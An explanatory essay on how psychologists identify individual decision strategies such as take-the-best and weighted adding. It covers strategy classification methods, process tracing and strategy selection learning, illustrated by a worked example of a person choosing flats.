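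It may be easier to ask people for their reasons. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) collects preferences between clips of a simulated car, along with judgments about safety. A default category covers all other reasons, such as speed. If someone rejects a clip in which the car drives over grass and then crashes, the justification can identify the crash as the reason, which the preference alone could not do. But somebody has to decide beforehand which reasons to ask about, and people may not always know which reason determined their choice.

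## How is one person's strategy identified from choices?

An analyst needs to know whether a person has a priority order before trying to work it out. Psychologists test this with strategy classification. They work out which choices each of several rules would produce, then find the rule under which the person's actual choices are most probable. They developed the method for judgments of fact, such as which of two products is better when four experts have rated both. These judgments are easier to analyse than Nora's tastes because the experimenter tells participants how reliable each expert is. That information determines both the order in which the ratings are used in take-the-best and their weights in a weighted sum.

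### Three types of pair

The psychologists Bröder and Schiffer proposed the method in 2003. *Generalized outcome-based strategy classification* (Hilbig and Moshagen, 2014) reproduces Bröder and Schiffer's three types of pair. Each option is written as four digits, which show whether it has each of four yes/no attributes with validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
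| Option A | 1110 | 1000 | 1110 |
| Option B | 0101 | 0110 | 0111 |
| Take-the-best predicts | A | A | A |
| Weighted adding predicts | A | B | A |
| Equal weighting predicts | A | B | guess |

For weighted adding, each attribute's weight is its validity minus 0.5, because an attribute with a validity of 0.5 predicts no better than chance. The weights are therefore 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Option A leads by 0.5 in type 1 and by 0.3 in type 3, while option B leads by 0.1 in type 2.

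Only type 2 distinguishes take-the-best from weighted adding. It is Nora's choice between flats A (100) and B (011), with a fourth attribute that neither flat has. Type 3 distinguishes the two kinds of weighing, and type 1 shows how often a person makes a mistake when all three rules lead to the same option.

Pairs like type 2 are rare. Four yes/no attributes give 40 kinds of pair, and with these weights take-the-best and weighted adding choose differently on only two of them, 1000 against 0110 and 1000 against 0111. A researcher who doesn't look for such pairs can easily credit one rule for correct predictions that other rules also make. Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner (2011), in *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making*, give the priority heuristic as an example. The study that introduced it used gambles on which it agreed with an established theory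 89% of the time. The heuristic performed dramatically worse when later researchers added more gambles on which the two disagreed.

### A worked example

Suppose Nora takes part in such an experiment. She sees each type of pair ten times and chooses option A nine times for type 1, eight for type 2 and nine for type 3.

The method assumes that she follows one rule throughout but slips with the same probability on every pair. If the rule is take-the-best, she slipped 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 times, so the best estimate of her error rate is 4/30. If it is weighted adding, she slipped 1 + 8 + 1 = 10 times, and the best estimate is 10/30. The likelihoods of her choices are then

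take-the-best: (4/30)⁴ × (26/30)²⁶

weighted adding: (10/30)¹⁰ × (20/30)²⁰

The first likelihood is about 1,500 times the second, 7,400 times the likelihood under equal weighting, and 8,200 times the likelihood under pure guessing.

The result depends on using one error rate for all three types. With a separate rate for each type, weighted adding would fit perfectly, with error rates of 10%, 80% and 10%. But someone who goes against a rule 80% of the time is departing from it regularly, not making occasional mistakes. Simply counting how many choices match each rule misses this distinction because it treats both kinds of mismatch the same.

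Researchers usually also reject any rule that needs an error rate above 30% or 40%, and check that the winning rule fits the choices well, not just better than the other rules. Someone using take-the-best would be expected to choose A about 8.7 times in each type, which is close to Nora's 9, 8 and 9. Someone using weighted adding would be expected to choose A 6.7, 3.3 and 6.7 times, and would differ from those numbers as much as Nora did only about once in 2,000 times.

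### People who slip more on close choices

People who weigh probably make more mistakes when the two sums are close, as in the logit model, so a constant error rate is implausible for them. Hilbig and Moshagen simulated weighers of this kind, who chose A 88% of the time in type 1, 40% in type 2 and 77% in type 3. The standard method identified fewer than 30% of them as weighted adders, left 67% unclassified and assigned the rest to other rules.

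Hilbig and Moshagen therefore replaced the constant error rate with an ordering of error rates. A weighted adder may err at different rates on different types, as long as the rate is lowest in type 1, where the lead is largest, and highest in type 2, where the lead is smallest. No rate may exceed 50%.

This change makes Nora's choices much weaker evidence. A weigher with error rates of 10%, 50% and 10% now counts as a weighted adder and would in effect toss a coin in type 2. Ten coin tosses have about a 5% chance of giving A at least eight times. Take-the-best still fits Nora's choices better than weighted adding, but only by a factor of 5 instead of 1,500.

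However, that comparison is biased towards weighted adding, because a rule that allows more combinations of error rates can fit more data by luck. In Bayesian versions of the method, such as Lee's (2016), the analyst averages the likelihood over all the error rates a rule allows, instead of using only the best one. Averaging penalises a flexible rule, since most of the rates it allows fit badly. The table shows how strongly Nora's choices favour take-the-best under each approach. The averages treat all permitted error rates up to 50% as equally plausible beforehand.

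| Rival rule | Best-fitting error rates | Average over error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding, same error rate on every type | 1,500 to 1 | 1,100 to 1 |
| Weighted adding, more errors on closer choices | 5 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

Even 19 to 1 may overstate the case for take-the-best. If only one person in ten uses it and the other nine use the more error-prone weighing strategy, the odds that Nora uses take-the-best are about 2 to 1. The analyst should show her more pairs before deciding.

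### Penalties for flexibility

A rule's flexibility depends on more than how many numbers the analyst has to estimate, so the common penalty based on that count isn't enough. Davis-Stober and Brown (2011) explain this in *A shift in strategy or "error"?* by comparing a description in which a person errs at most 3% of the time with one that allows errors up to 20% of the time. Each has one unknown error rate, but the looser description can fit many more records.

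Their alternative, normalized maximum likelihood, divides a rule's best likelihood for the actual choices by the sum of its best likelihoods for every possible set of choices. For 30 choices under take-the-best, that sum is about 1.6 with the 3% limit and 2.9 with the 20% limit. Someone who makes no errors fits perfectly under either limit, so the method favours the 3% limit by 1.8 to 1, whereas counting parameters would score the two limits equally. With Nora's four errors, the method favours the 20% limit by about 12 to 1, even after dividing by the larger sum.

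Davis-Stober and Brown also considered models in which a person switches between rules instead of following one rule with errors. They found that in Tversky's data on gambles, a single rule with errors best described some people, and switching best described others. A later section covers people who switch.

Hilbig and Moshagen used a closely related penalty with their ordered error rates. They simulated 1,000 people for each of four strategies, with 30 choices of each type, and the method identified the correct strategy for 97% of them. The rate ranged from 93% for guessers to nearly 100% for users of take-the-best. Their penalty is reliable only with at least 27 choices of each type, so Nora's ten would be too few.

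*Formalizing and Comparing Psychologically Plausible Models of Multiattribute Decisions* (Heck, Hilbig and Moshagen, 2017) extended the same idea to take-the-best. In one version of the rule, people err more often when they have to go further down the list of attributes to find a difference. With 40 choices of each of four types, the method correctly classified more than 90% of the simulated users of each strategy.

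These recovery rates come from simulated people who all used one of the listed rules, so they are upper limits on how well the method works with real people.

### Choosing the pairs systematically

With more rules and attributes, good pairs become difficult to find by hand, so Jekel and colleagues automate the search. Their program computes each rule's prediction for every possible pair of options, measures the distance between every two rules' predictions, and ranks the pairs by the average distance. The experimenter uses the top-ranked pairs and checks that they separate every two rules well enough. In one of their examples, the selection includes 1000 against 0111, which is a better test than type 2 because a weighted adder has a clearer reason to choose B.

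Jekel and colleagues tested the method on simulated people who each used one of five strategies. These were the familiar rules, guessing, and a network model in which evidence for the leading option gains influence as the decision proceeds. Each simulated person made 60 choices, of which between 10% and 25% were errors. Using choices alone, the method identified the right strategy 76% of the time with the best pairs, 42% with randomly drawn pairs, and only 18% with pairs from the middle or bottom of the ranking, which is no better than picking one of the five strategies at random. Adding decision times raised the rate for the best pairs to 93%.

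The 76% success rate is lower than Hilbig and Moshagen's 97%, probably because the network model often makes the same choices as a weighted sum. Such rates depend on how similar the listed rules are.

Jekel and colleagues acknowledge that highly diagnostic pairs may be rare in ordinary life, and that people may abandon a rule that works badly on such pairs. An experiment that uses them could therefore identify each participant's rule correctly but misrepresent how often people use that rule elsewhere.

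### How common is take-the-best?

When all the information is free and visible, most people seem to weigh it. Hilbig and Moshagen asked 79 people to choose between fictitious products in 96 pairs, with a table showing four expert ratings for each product. The standard method left more than a third of participants unclassified. The version with ordered error rates left only three unclassified, and some form of weighted adding best described 87% of participants.

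Heck and colleagues obtained similar results with 104 participants. They classified 78% as weighted adders and 9% as users of take-the-best with both normalized maximum likelihood and the Bayesian method. The methods differed mainly in which weighted adders they classified as having a constant error rate. In two of the four types of pair, the options tied on the most valid attribute, so users of take-the-best had to consider less valid attributes. Heck and colleagues found evidence against these users making more errors on those pairs.

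On one crucial pair, 1000 (A) against 0110 (B), weighing the ratings was barely more accurate than take-the-best. If the ratings are independent, B is the better product about 51% of the time. Participants who chose B therefore seem to have combined the ratings because they found it natural, not because take-the-best was clearly worse.

However, the strategy people use depends on the experimental conditions. In experiments by Bröder (2000) and by Newell and Shanks (2003), participants had to pay for information, which gave them a reason to stop at the first attribute that distinguished the options. In *Challenging some common beliefs*, Bröder and Newell (2008) review their own experiments on such conditions, including time pressure and having to recall the attributes from memory. They question the usual assumption that weighing attributes takes much more mental effort than a rule like take-the-best.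 If they are right, the low figures from experiments with free information are less surprising, since a simpler rule would have saved participants little effort.

Expertise doesn't have a consistent effect on which strategy people use. *Loan officers' decision strategies*, a preliminary version of a study by Boksem, Fattobene and colleagues, reports an experiment with 42 loan officers from a large Dutch bank. In each of 30 trials, the officers judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. Weighted adding best described 62% of the officers, equal weighting 21% and take-the-best 14%. For one officer, equal weighting and take-the-best fitted equally well.

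Two studies cited by Boksem and colleagues found the opposite result with other experts. In Garcia-Retamero and Dhami (2009), police officers and burglars judged which of two properties a burglar would target. In Pachur and Marinello (2013), airport customs officers judged which passengers were smuggling drugs. In both studies, take-the-best was the most common strategy among the experts, and experts used it more than novices did.

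One theory of expertise is that practice makes weighing automatic, so experts weigh more. Another is that experts learn that simple rules do well where information is unreliable and feedback is scarce. Boksem and colleagues point out that commercial lending is such an environment, so their result counts against the second theory. The results for burglars and customs officers count against the first.

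Task size may be part of the explanation. According to Boksem and colleagues, Biggs and others found in 1985 that loan officers relied more on noncompensatory strategies as the task grew, and more on compensatory ones when the companies were similar. Someone choosing among forty flats may therefore use strict priority more often than these experiments with pairs suggest.

### When the true rule is not on the list

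The method can only identify rules that the researcher lists. If a person uses another rule, the method may assign them to the closest listed one. Hilbig and Moshagen simulated 1,000 people who ignored the most valid attribute and counted advantages on the other three. The method classified 93% of them as using equal weighting and 7% as guessing. Equal weighting is a related rule, but it uses all four attributes, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the 93% considered the attribute they ignored.

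In *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, Moshagen and Hilbig (2011) object to comparing rules without checking whether even the best one fits. One remedy is to add a catch-all model with a separate, unrestricted error rate for each type of pair. This model can match any pattern of choices, but it receives the largest penalty for flexibility, so it is selected only when every listed rule fits badly. With this model included, the method correctly left 99.9% of the 1,000 simulated people unclassified.

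The catch-all model cannot detect an unlisted rule that predicts exactly the same choices as a listed one. Suppose Nora follows a strict priority order but puts the second attribute ahead of the first. In types 1 and 3, the options tie on the second attribute, so she chooses A based on the first. In type 2, she chooses B. Her choices are A, B, A, exactly as weighted adding predicts. The method would classify her as a weighted adder even if she never made a mistake and faced each pair a thousand times.

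The opposite mistake can also happen, where someone is counted as a user of take-the-best but isn't one. Someone with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would choose A in all three types, and so would someone who looked only at the first attribute and guessed whenever it was tied.

This problem probably has a modest effect on the experiments with fictitious products, because participants who know the experts' validities have little reason to reorder them. It could matter more for loan officers, who may disagree about which facts about a company are most important. It is a serious obstacle for tastes, because nobody can tell Nora which attribute should come first. An analyst would have to estimate her order, choose diagnostic pairs to suit it, and test it on new choices.

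Recent work suggests that the usual list of rules is incomplete. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, built a system in which language models propose theories of choice, design experiments to distinguish between them, and revise the theory that does worse. The system ran ten online experiments with 250 people, who chose between products with yes/no expert ratings. It started with take-the-best and weighted adding and arrived at a weighted sum in which each rating's weight is its validity raised to a power.

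The power differs from person to person. A power of 0 weights all attributes equally, and a power of 1 uses the validities themselves as weights. High powers give the most valid attribute so much weight that the rule behaves like take-the-best. With validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, any power above about 4.9 makes the same choice as take-the-best in every pair. On this account, take-the-best is one end of a scale, and the number of people counted as using it depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

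Jagadish and colleagues also tested the model on Hilbig and Moshagen's data. Its predictions of how often people chose each option were typically off by 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for weighted adding and 28 for both take-the-best and equal weighting. The model's lead over weighted adding is small relative to the uncertainty in these figures, and although it leads take-the-best by more, the uncertainty about that rule's score is also large.

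In a preregistered follow-up experiment with graded ratings, the researchers chose pairs on which take-the-best disagreed with a weighted sum that gives each additional rating point less weight than the last. People's choices matched the weighted sum about 63% of the time. The remaining choices, more than a third, matched take-the-best, though some of them could be errors.

Ordered search may still be part of the explanation. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, ran the same system on Centaur, a language model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments. In one resulting theory, people check attributes in order of validity, as in take-the-best, and stop at the first one with a large enough relative difference. If there is none, they choose by a weighted sum. In ten experiments where real people gave graded ratings, this rule's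 predictions were typically off by about 14 points, compared with 33 for take-the-best. A person who followed this rule would seem to apply strict priorities on some pairs and weigh the attributes on others.

Both studies test theories against choices pooled across people, so neither shows how many individuals use take-the-best. A group with a few strict users of take-the-best and many weighers could produce much the same pooled choices as a group in which everyone weighs with a moderate power.

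## What does watching the search for information add?

Someone whose weights are steep enough makes the same choices as a user of take-the-best, but the two may reach those choices differently. If Nora decides by noise alone, she doesn't need to look at the rent, whereas someone who adds up advantages does. Psychologists therefore record what people look at, in what order and for how long, a method they call process tracing.

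### Ways to observe a decision

An information board hides each fact about each option behind a card, and participants turn over the cards they want to see. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) describes a computer version, Mouselab, in detail. A box opens when the cursor enters it and closes when the cursor leaves, so participants see only one value at a time. The program records the order and length of every look. Moving between boxes takes less than a tenth of a second, so participants spend most of the time between looks deciding where to look next.

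Eye tracking records where people look on an ordinary display, with no information hidden. Measuring response times requires only a clock. Gaissmaier, Fific and Rieskamp (2011), in *Analyzing response times to understand decision processes*, discuss their use when two models predict the same choices through different mechanisms. Researchers can also ask people to think aloud, or to explain a choice afterwards. Asking afterwards doesn't disturb the decision, but *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation* notes that people may forget or make up their reasons, and may not have access to their own thinking.

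### What each rule predicts

Researchers usually measure how much information people look at, whether they move between options on the same attribute or between attributes of the same option, and how evenly they divide their time among the attributes.

| Rule | Boxes opened | Direction of search | Time per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | until one attribute decides | attribute by attribute | uneven |
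| Elimination by aspects | fewer as options drop out | attribute by attribute | uneven |
| Take the first option that meets every minimum | until an option passes | option by option | uneven |
| Weighted additive | all | option by option | even |
| Equal weighting | all, except the weights | option by option | even |
| Majority (keep the option that is better on more attributes) | all, except the weights | attribute by attribute | even |

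People using the majority rule search in the same direction as people using strict priority, even though the majority rule is compensatory, so direction alone doesn't identify a priority rule. *Identifying decision strategies* (Riedl, Brandstätter and Roithmayr, 2008) therefore combines several measures. It compares 13 rules on nine characteristics, then uses six of those characteristics to construct one measure based on choices and three based on search. Adding the direction of search makes it possible to identify most of the 13 rules.

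The standard index of direction counts the moves between one look and the next:

index = (option-wise moves − attribute-wise moves) / (option-wise moves + attribute-wise moves)

The search index runs from −1 for pure attribute-wise search to +1 for pure option-wise search. Suppose Nora is choosing among three flats. She opens the noise boxes for A, B and C, finds that A and C tie and B is louder, then opens the travel time for C and finally for A. Three of her moves stay on the same attribute, and one, from C's noise to C's travel time, stays within a flat. Her index is (1 − 3)/(1 + 3) = −0.5, although she followed strict priority perfectly. If she had gone from C's noise straight to A's travel time, that move would have counted as neither kind, and her index would have been −1. Either way, she opened five of the nine boxes and never looked at a rent.

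The index also depends on the shape of the display. With two options and four attributes, each box has three others in the same option but only one on the same attribute. Someone who opened boxes at random would therefore score about +0.5. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, use a measure by Böckenholt and Hynan that corrects for this:

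SM = √N × [(GR/N)(o − a) − (R − G)] / √(G²(R − 1) + R²(G − 1))

Here G is the number of options, R the number of attributes, N the number of moves, o the number of option-wise moves, and a the number of attribute-wise moves. The result is roughly the number of standard errors between the observed search and random search. Nora's five looks give −1.5, which is not enough to rule out that she opened boxes at random.

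### Searching against the clock

Payne, Bettman and Johnson tested whether people change how they search when time is short, in a report that led to a well-known 1988 article. Sixteen students chose among four gambles at a time. The gambles had the same four possible outcomes, with the same probabilities, but different payoffs, so the probabilities worked like attribute weights. Each student made 40 choices, half of them with a 15-second limit. The probabilities were similar in half of the choices and very unequal in the other half.

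| Average | No limit | 15 seconds | Similar probabilities | Unequal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened, counting repeats | 35.0 | 16.7 | 28.9 | 23.8 |
| Seconds per look | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Share of time on the most likely outcome | 37% | 40% | 34% | 44% |
| Search index | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.37 |

Under the time limit, students looked at boxes faster and opened fewer of them. They averaged 16.7 looks at a display of 20 boxes, so they often left some closed. The direction of their search hardly changed, and the change narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students also divided their time among the outcomes less evenly, which is better evidence that they changed their approach. When Payne and colleagues gave ten other students 25 seconds, they sped up but searched in the same direction as before. The researchers suggest that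 people under time pressure first work faster, then concentrate on the most important information, and change their rule only if that isn't enough. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two small groups.

Unequal probabilities affected the direction of search about four times as much as the time limit did. People who carefully weigh all the outcomes would search in much the same way, so this need not indicate a move towards strict priority. Suppose one outcome has a probability of 85%, and one gamble pays at least $3 more than its rivals if that outcome occurs. That lead is worth at least $2.55 on average. Payoffs ranged from 1 cent to $9.99, so the other three outcomes together could offset at most $1.50 of it. Someone who maximises average winnings can therefore stop after comparing the gambles on the most likely outcome. If all four outcomes were equally likely, a $3 lead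 on one would be worth only 75 cents, and they would have to keep looking.

The results for accuracy suggest that searching attribute by attribute was a shortcut. Without a time limit, students who searched more option by option tended to choose gambles with higher average winnings. When time was short and the probabilities were unequal, students who searched more attribute by attribute did better, as a computer simulation had predicted. In the later experiments of *When time is money*, where delay had a cost, participants told to emphasise accuracy had lower expected winnings than those told to save effort.

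### The dispute over the priority heuristic

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed that people choose between gambles in three steps:

1. Compare the lowest prizes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the highest prize, take the gamble with the higher one.
2. Otherwise compare the chances of getting the lowest prize. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the smaller chance.
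3. Otherwise take the gamble with the higher top prize.

The tenth is rounded to a convenient number such as 10, 20 or 50. The heuristic is meant for difficult choices, not for pairs in which one gamble is plainly better.

When people chose between an 80% chance of 4,000 and a certain 3,000, 80% took the certain prize. The heuristic predicts this because the lowest prizes, 0 and 3,000, differ enough to decide the choice. When the chances were a quarter as large, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Here both lowest prizes are 0, and the chances of getting 0, 80% and 75%, are too close to decide, so the heuristic predicts that people will choose the higher top prize. Expected utility theory can't explain both choices, because the first implies that 3,000 is worth more than four fifths as much as 4,000 and the second implies that it is worth less.

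Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, tested whether people also search for information as the heuristic implies. They found that it captured some of the variation in attention to prizes but not the frequent moves between a prize and its probability, which someone who multiplies the two would make. By Pachur and colleagues' count, 11 of the 28 tests went in the direction the heuristic predicts, 3 went the other way and 14 were not significant.

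In *Postscript*, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2008) reply that people first read everything once and only then apply a rule. They also object to how the ratio of moves from a prize to its probability to moves along an attribute is interpreted, with 1 as the dividing line between weighing and priority search. By their calculation, weighing gives a ratio of 4 and priority search gives 0.5. If half the participants did each, the average ratio would be 2.25, which is above 1 and so would suggest that most people weighed.

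This defence makes the heuristic harder to test. For a choice based on the lowest prize, the heuristic predicts eight moves, seven in the reading phase and only one in the choice phase. Pachur and colleagues compared its predictions with the searches of 40 students, who each made 24 choices between two gambles in Mouselab. The table covers the choices that, according to the heuristic, should be based on the lowest prize. Its last row applies the simple index to these percentages.

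| Moves | Priority heuristic | Weighing | Random search | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between a prize and its probability | 50% | 57% | 14% | 36% |
| Other moves within a gamble | 25% | 29% | 29% | 19% |
| Along an attribute | 25% | 14% | 14% | 24% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 43% | 20% |
| Simple search index | +0.50 | +0.71 | +0.50 | +0.39 |

A person who follows the priority heuristic would seem to search mainly option by option, and would score the same as someone opening boxes at random. Over all the choices, the heuristic predicted the moves better than either weighing or random search did, and weighing did no better than random search.

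The heuristic predicted how often people looked at each attribute less accurately than weighing did. But weighing predicts equal attention to every attribute, and so does random search. People also didn't look more often when the heuristic needed more steps. They averaged 13.2 looks when it needed one step and 11.9 when it needed three. Pachur and colleagues conclude that how often people look at an attribute is at most weakly related to its weight in the choice, and depends instead on how similar the gambles are. If this holds for flats, how often Nora looks at rents would be weak evidence of how much she cares about them.

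Neither side has a good model of how people search. In Birnbaum's experiments, people combined small changes and gave up advantages that had previously decided their choice, which is more direct evidence against the heuristic. Its supporters can reply that people use it only for some gambles. In a second experiment, Pachur and colleagues found that people seemed to rely on it more in difficult problems and to make more trade-offs in easy ones.

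### Adding times and confidence to choices

Glöckner (2009), in *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically*, extends strategy classification to include how long people take and how confident they are. For each rule, the method multiplies three likelihoods:

L = L(choices) × L(response times) × L(confidence)

Glöckner models choices with a constant error rate, as before. He assumes that the logarithm of the response time follows a normal distribution, whose average may differ between types of pair, and that confidence is also normally distributed. Take-the-best implies longer response times when the options tie on the most valid attribute, and less confidence when a less valid one decides. Weighted adding implies equal response times, because the person always does the same calculation, and more confidence when one sum is much larger. The method penalises rules with more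 adjustable numbers and selects the rule with the best score.

Glöckner simulated people who made 60 choices each. The table shows how often the method identified the right rule when they erred on 25% of their choices.

| True rule | Choices only | Choices, times and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 93% | 96% |
| Equal weighting | 79% | 94% |
| Weighted adding, deliberate or intuitive | 88% | 96% |
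| Guessing | 61% | 83% |

The extra data helped, but the simulation generated people's times and confidence from the rules' own predictions. Deliberate and intuitive weighing lead to the same choices, so the method needed large differences in time and confidence to tell them apart. When these differences were small, it mostly classified intuitive weighers as deliberate ones.

The pairs must also be ones that can distinguish a weigher from someone who follows a priority order. A weigher may slow down when the two sums are close, contrary to the assumption of equal times. Suppose Nora's weights are 4, 2 and 1, so that she chooses exactly as a priority order would. Flat 100 beats 000 by 4 points but beats 011 by only 1. If she weighs, she should take longer over the second pair. If she stops at noise, she should take equally long over both. Comparing her time on 100 against 000 with her time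 on 010 against 001 would not distinguish the two methods, because the second pair is both closer in points and tied on noise, so either kind of chooser would be slower on it.

Suppose Nora typically takes 4 seconds over the first pair and 6 over the second, and her log times have a standard deviation of 0.5 for each pair. With ten repetitions of each pair, a model that allows the typical times to differ fits about 5 times as well as one that does not. With thirty of each, it fits about 100 times as well, before any penalty for the extra parameter. The result from thirty repetitions would be good evidence that the difference in times was not due to noise alone, even though every choice fitted her priority order. This requires Nora to treat each repetition as a new decision rather than just remember her last answer.

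### When closed boxes are informative

A full search is weak evidence that someone weighed the reasons against each other. Brandstätter and colleagues say that a person can look at all the reasons and base the choice on only one. Nora, for example, may open every box out of curiosity and still decide by noise alone.

A short search is weak evidence of strict priority, because people who weigh attributes can stop early too. Suppose Nora gives noise, travel time and rent weights of 4, 3 and 2. She opens the noise boxes for two flats and finds that only one is quiet, which puts it 4 points ahead. She then opens the travel times. She needs to check the rents only if the other flat is nearer, because otherwise rent can't change the result. Opening the travel times after noise had given one flat the lead suggests that she is weighing, but with weights of 4, 2 and 1 she could have weighed and still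 stopped at noise. Some experiments make early stopping more attractive. For example, the version of Mouselab in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* charges participants for gathering information.

The equipment may also change the search. Glöckner, citing his 2008 work with Betsch, argues that Mouselab forces people to take in facts one at a time and prevents the quick comparisons on which intuitive weighing depends. This should make weighing look rarer than it is on an open display. Yet Brandstätter and colleagues point out that attribute-wise search shows up least in Mouselab, more in eye tracking and most in verbal reports. A 1983 study found it in about half of the eye-movement patterns but in over two thirds of the verbal reports. Estimates of how many people search by attribute therefore depend on the method. *Role of process data in the development and testing of process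 models* argues for checking findings from one method against others.

Pachur and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which Su and others recorded how people searched when they chose freely and when they followed a weighing procedure. The search patterns were very different. With this comparison, researchers don't have to guess what search looks like during weighing, although people who weigh intuitively may not search like people who do the sums deliberately.

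Comparisons within one method are safer, because the same equipment affects both conditions. So the finding that people search differently when time is short, or when one attribute matters far more than the rest, is more reliable than any count of priority users. Unopened boxes also rule out some influences on a choice. If Nora never opens the rent for either flat, the actual rents can't have affected her choice, though her guess about them might have.

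A researcher can learn more by changing what the closed boxes might contain. Suppose Nora has plenty of time and opening boxes is free. The researcher tells her that rents in the next set of flats differ by up to £1,000 a month, instead of up to £100 as before. If she starts opening the rent boxes for flats that differ in noise, she was probably ignoring rent because the differences were too small to matter. If she still leaves them closed, her priority for quiet is harder to explain as a way of saving time.

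## What if people switch between strategies?

Strategy classification assumes that a person follows one rule throughout and departs from it only by mistake. Suppose Nora uses strict priority on a random half of occasions and otherwise adds up weights of 4 for quiet, 3 for near and 2 for cheap. The two rules disagree only about flats A (100) and B (011), so she chooses A over B half the time and always makes the same choice from each of the other 27 pairs.

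Someone who always weighs the attributes, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, would produce the same record. A and B tie at 5 points, so this person picks each half the time, and the other 27 choices are the same as Nora's. We couldn't tell the two people apart from choices between pairs of these eight flats, however many we observed. Someone who guesses would also pick A over B half the time, but would often pick a flat that is worse on at least one attribute and better on none.

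Classification by types of pair can go wrong here too. Suppose Nora mixed her rules in the earlier experiment, using priorities half the time. With ten choices of each type, she would be expected to choose option A 10, 5 and 10 times. With a constant error rate, take-the-best and weighted adding fit equally well, because each counts five choices as mistakes. Hilbig and Moshagen's version lets weighers err up to half the time on close pairs. It favours weighted adding by about 700 to 1 before any penalty for flexibility, so Nora would be classified as a weigher.

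A fourth attribute helps the analyst distinguish Nora from a weigher. The analyst can offer 1000 against 0110, and then 1000 against 0111. Nora would take 1000 half the time in both pairs, because each of her rules gives the same result in both. A weigher who was torn over the first pair would lean towards 0111 in the second, because it has an advantage that 0110 lacked.

### Random, triggered and learned switching

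People might switch for no visible reason, because the task changes, or because they learn that one rule works better.

| Kind of switching | Chance of using strict priority | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixing | the same on every occasion | the order of the choices carries no information |
| Triggered by the task | depends on the time limit, the number of options or the cost of information | choices shift when the experimenter changes that condition, and shift back |
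| Gradual learning | drifts towards the rule that has paid off | the drift follows the feedback |

Suppose Nora chooses between flats A and B 40 times and takes each 20 times. If she mixes at random, her record will contain about 21 runs of the same choice. If she changed her rule once, halfway through, it will contain two runs. An experimenter who puts all the hurried choices first would also see two runs, and couldn't tell whether the time limit or experience had caused the change. The experimenter should therefore vary the time limit in random order.

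Students in a study by Payne and colleagues concentrated more on the most likely outcome when time was short, which fits the idea that certain conditions trigger a switch in strategy. Unreliable information could be another trigger. *How The Bias-Variance Tradeoff Shapes Human Strategy Selection* points out that combining many uncertain estimates also combines their errors, so a simpler rule can be more accurate when uncertainty is high.

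### Learning which rule pays

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed the theory of strategy selection learning, in which people come to expect more from strategies that have earned them more. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, sets out the formulas. On occasion t, each strategy i has an expectancy qₜ(i), and the person selects it with probability

pₜ(i) = qₜ(i) / (sum of qₜ(j) over all strategies j)

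If the person used strategy i on the previous occasion and received payoff r, then

qₜ(i) = qₜ₋₁(i) + r

The expectancies of the other strategies stay the same. When two strategies recommend the option the person chose, they share the credit in proportion to their chances of selection. The starting expectancies are q₁(i) = (payoff for a correct choice) × w × βᵢ, where βᵢ is the person's initial leaning towards strategy i. A larger w makes learning slower. The theory also allows for mistakes in applying a strategy.

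Rieskamp fitted the theory to an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks (2003), in which 24 people made 180 choices between pairs of company shares. A correct choice earned 7 pence, and people could buy up to six facts for 1 penny each. Someone who bought all six could earn at most 1 penny, while guessing earned 3.5 pence on average. Anyone who worked this out beforehand would have used very little information from the start.

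The estimates gave 14 of the 24 people an initial leaning towards weighing, and the average leaning was 0.59 for weighing and 0.41 for take-the-best. With the average w of 18, the expectancies start at about 74 for weighing and 52 for take-the-best. If we ignore the cost of the facts and take-the-best earns 7 pence four times, its expectancy rises to 80 and it becomes the more likely choice. After 20 successes, the probability of choosing it is 72%.

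By the end, take-the-best predicted choices best on average. But the participants also had to learn which facts were most reliable, and the experimenters didn't tell them the order until after 60 choices. Some of the apparent switch to take-the-best may therefore come from people who used a priority rule all along but started with the wrong order.

Bröder and Schiffer (2006) tested whether people switch again when the rewards change. Participants chose among three shares 160 times, and for half of the participants the more profitable rule changed after the first 80 choices. The table gives the proportion of participants whom Rieskamp classified as using take-the-best. He classified the rest as weighers, except for three people he could not classify. The figures for the first 80 choices combine participants whose rewards later changed with those whose rewards did not.

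| Better rule, first half | Better rule, second half | Take-the-best, first half | Take-the-best, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Take-the-best | 79% | 77% |
| Take-the-best | Weighing | 79% | 73% |
| Weighing | Weighing | 42% | 30% |
| Weighing | Take-the-best | 42% | 65% |

Few people seem to have given up take-the-best when weighing became more profitable. These are net changes, so more people may have switched, with some moving in each direction. The result also depends on which rules the analysis includes. Bröder and Schiffer included more kinds of weighing in their own analysis and found no move to take-the-best in the last group.

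Strategy selection learning explains the slow change in two ways. A long run of success gives one rule a large lead in expectancy, and someone who rarely tries the other rule is unlikely to discover that it now does better. The theory predicts even slower change than Bröder and Schiffer observed. In Rieskamp's simulation, people who had learned take-the-best would need about 100 more choices after the experiment ended before weighing became more likely. He therefore considered adding forgetting to the theory.

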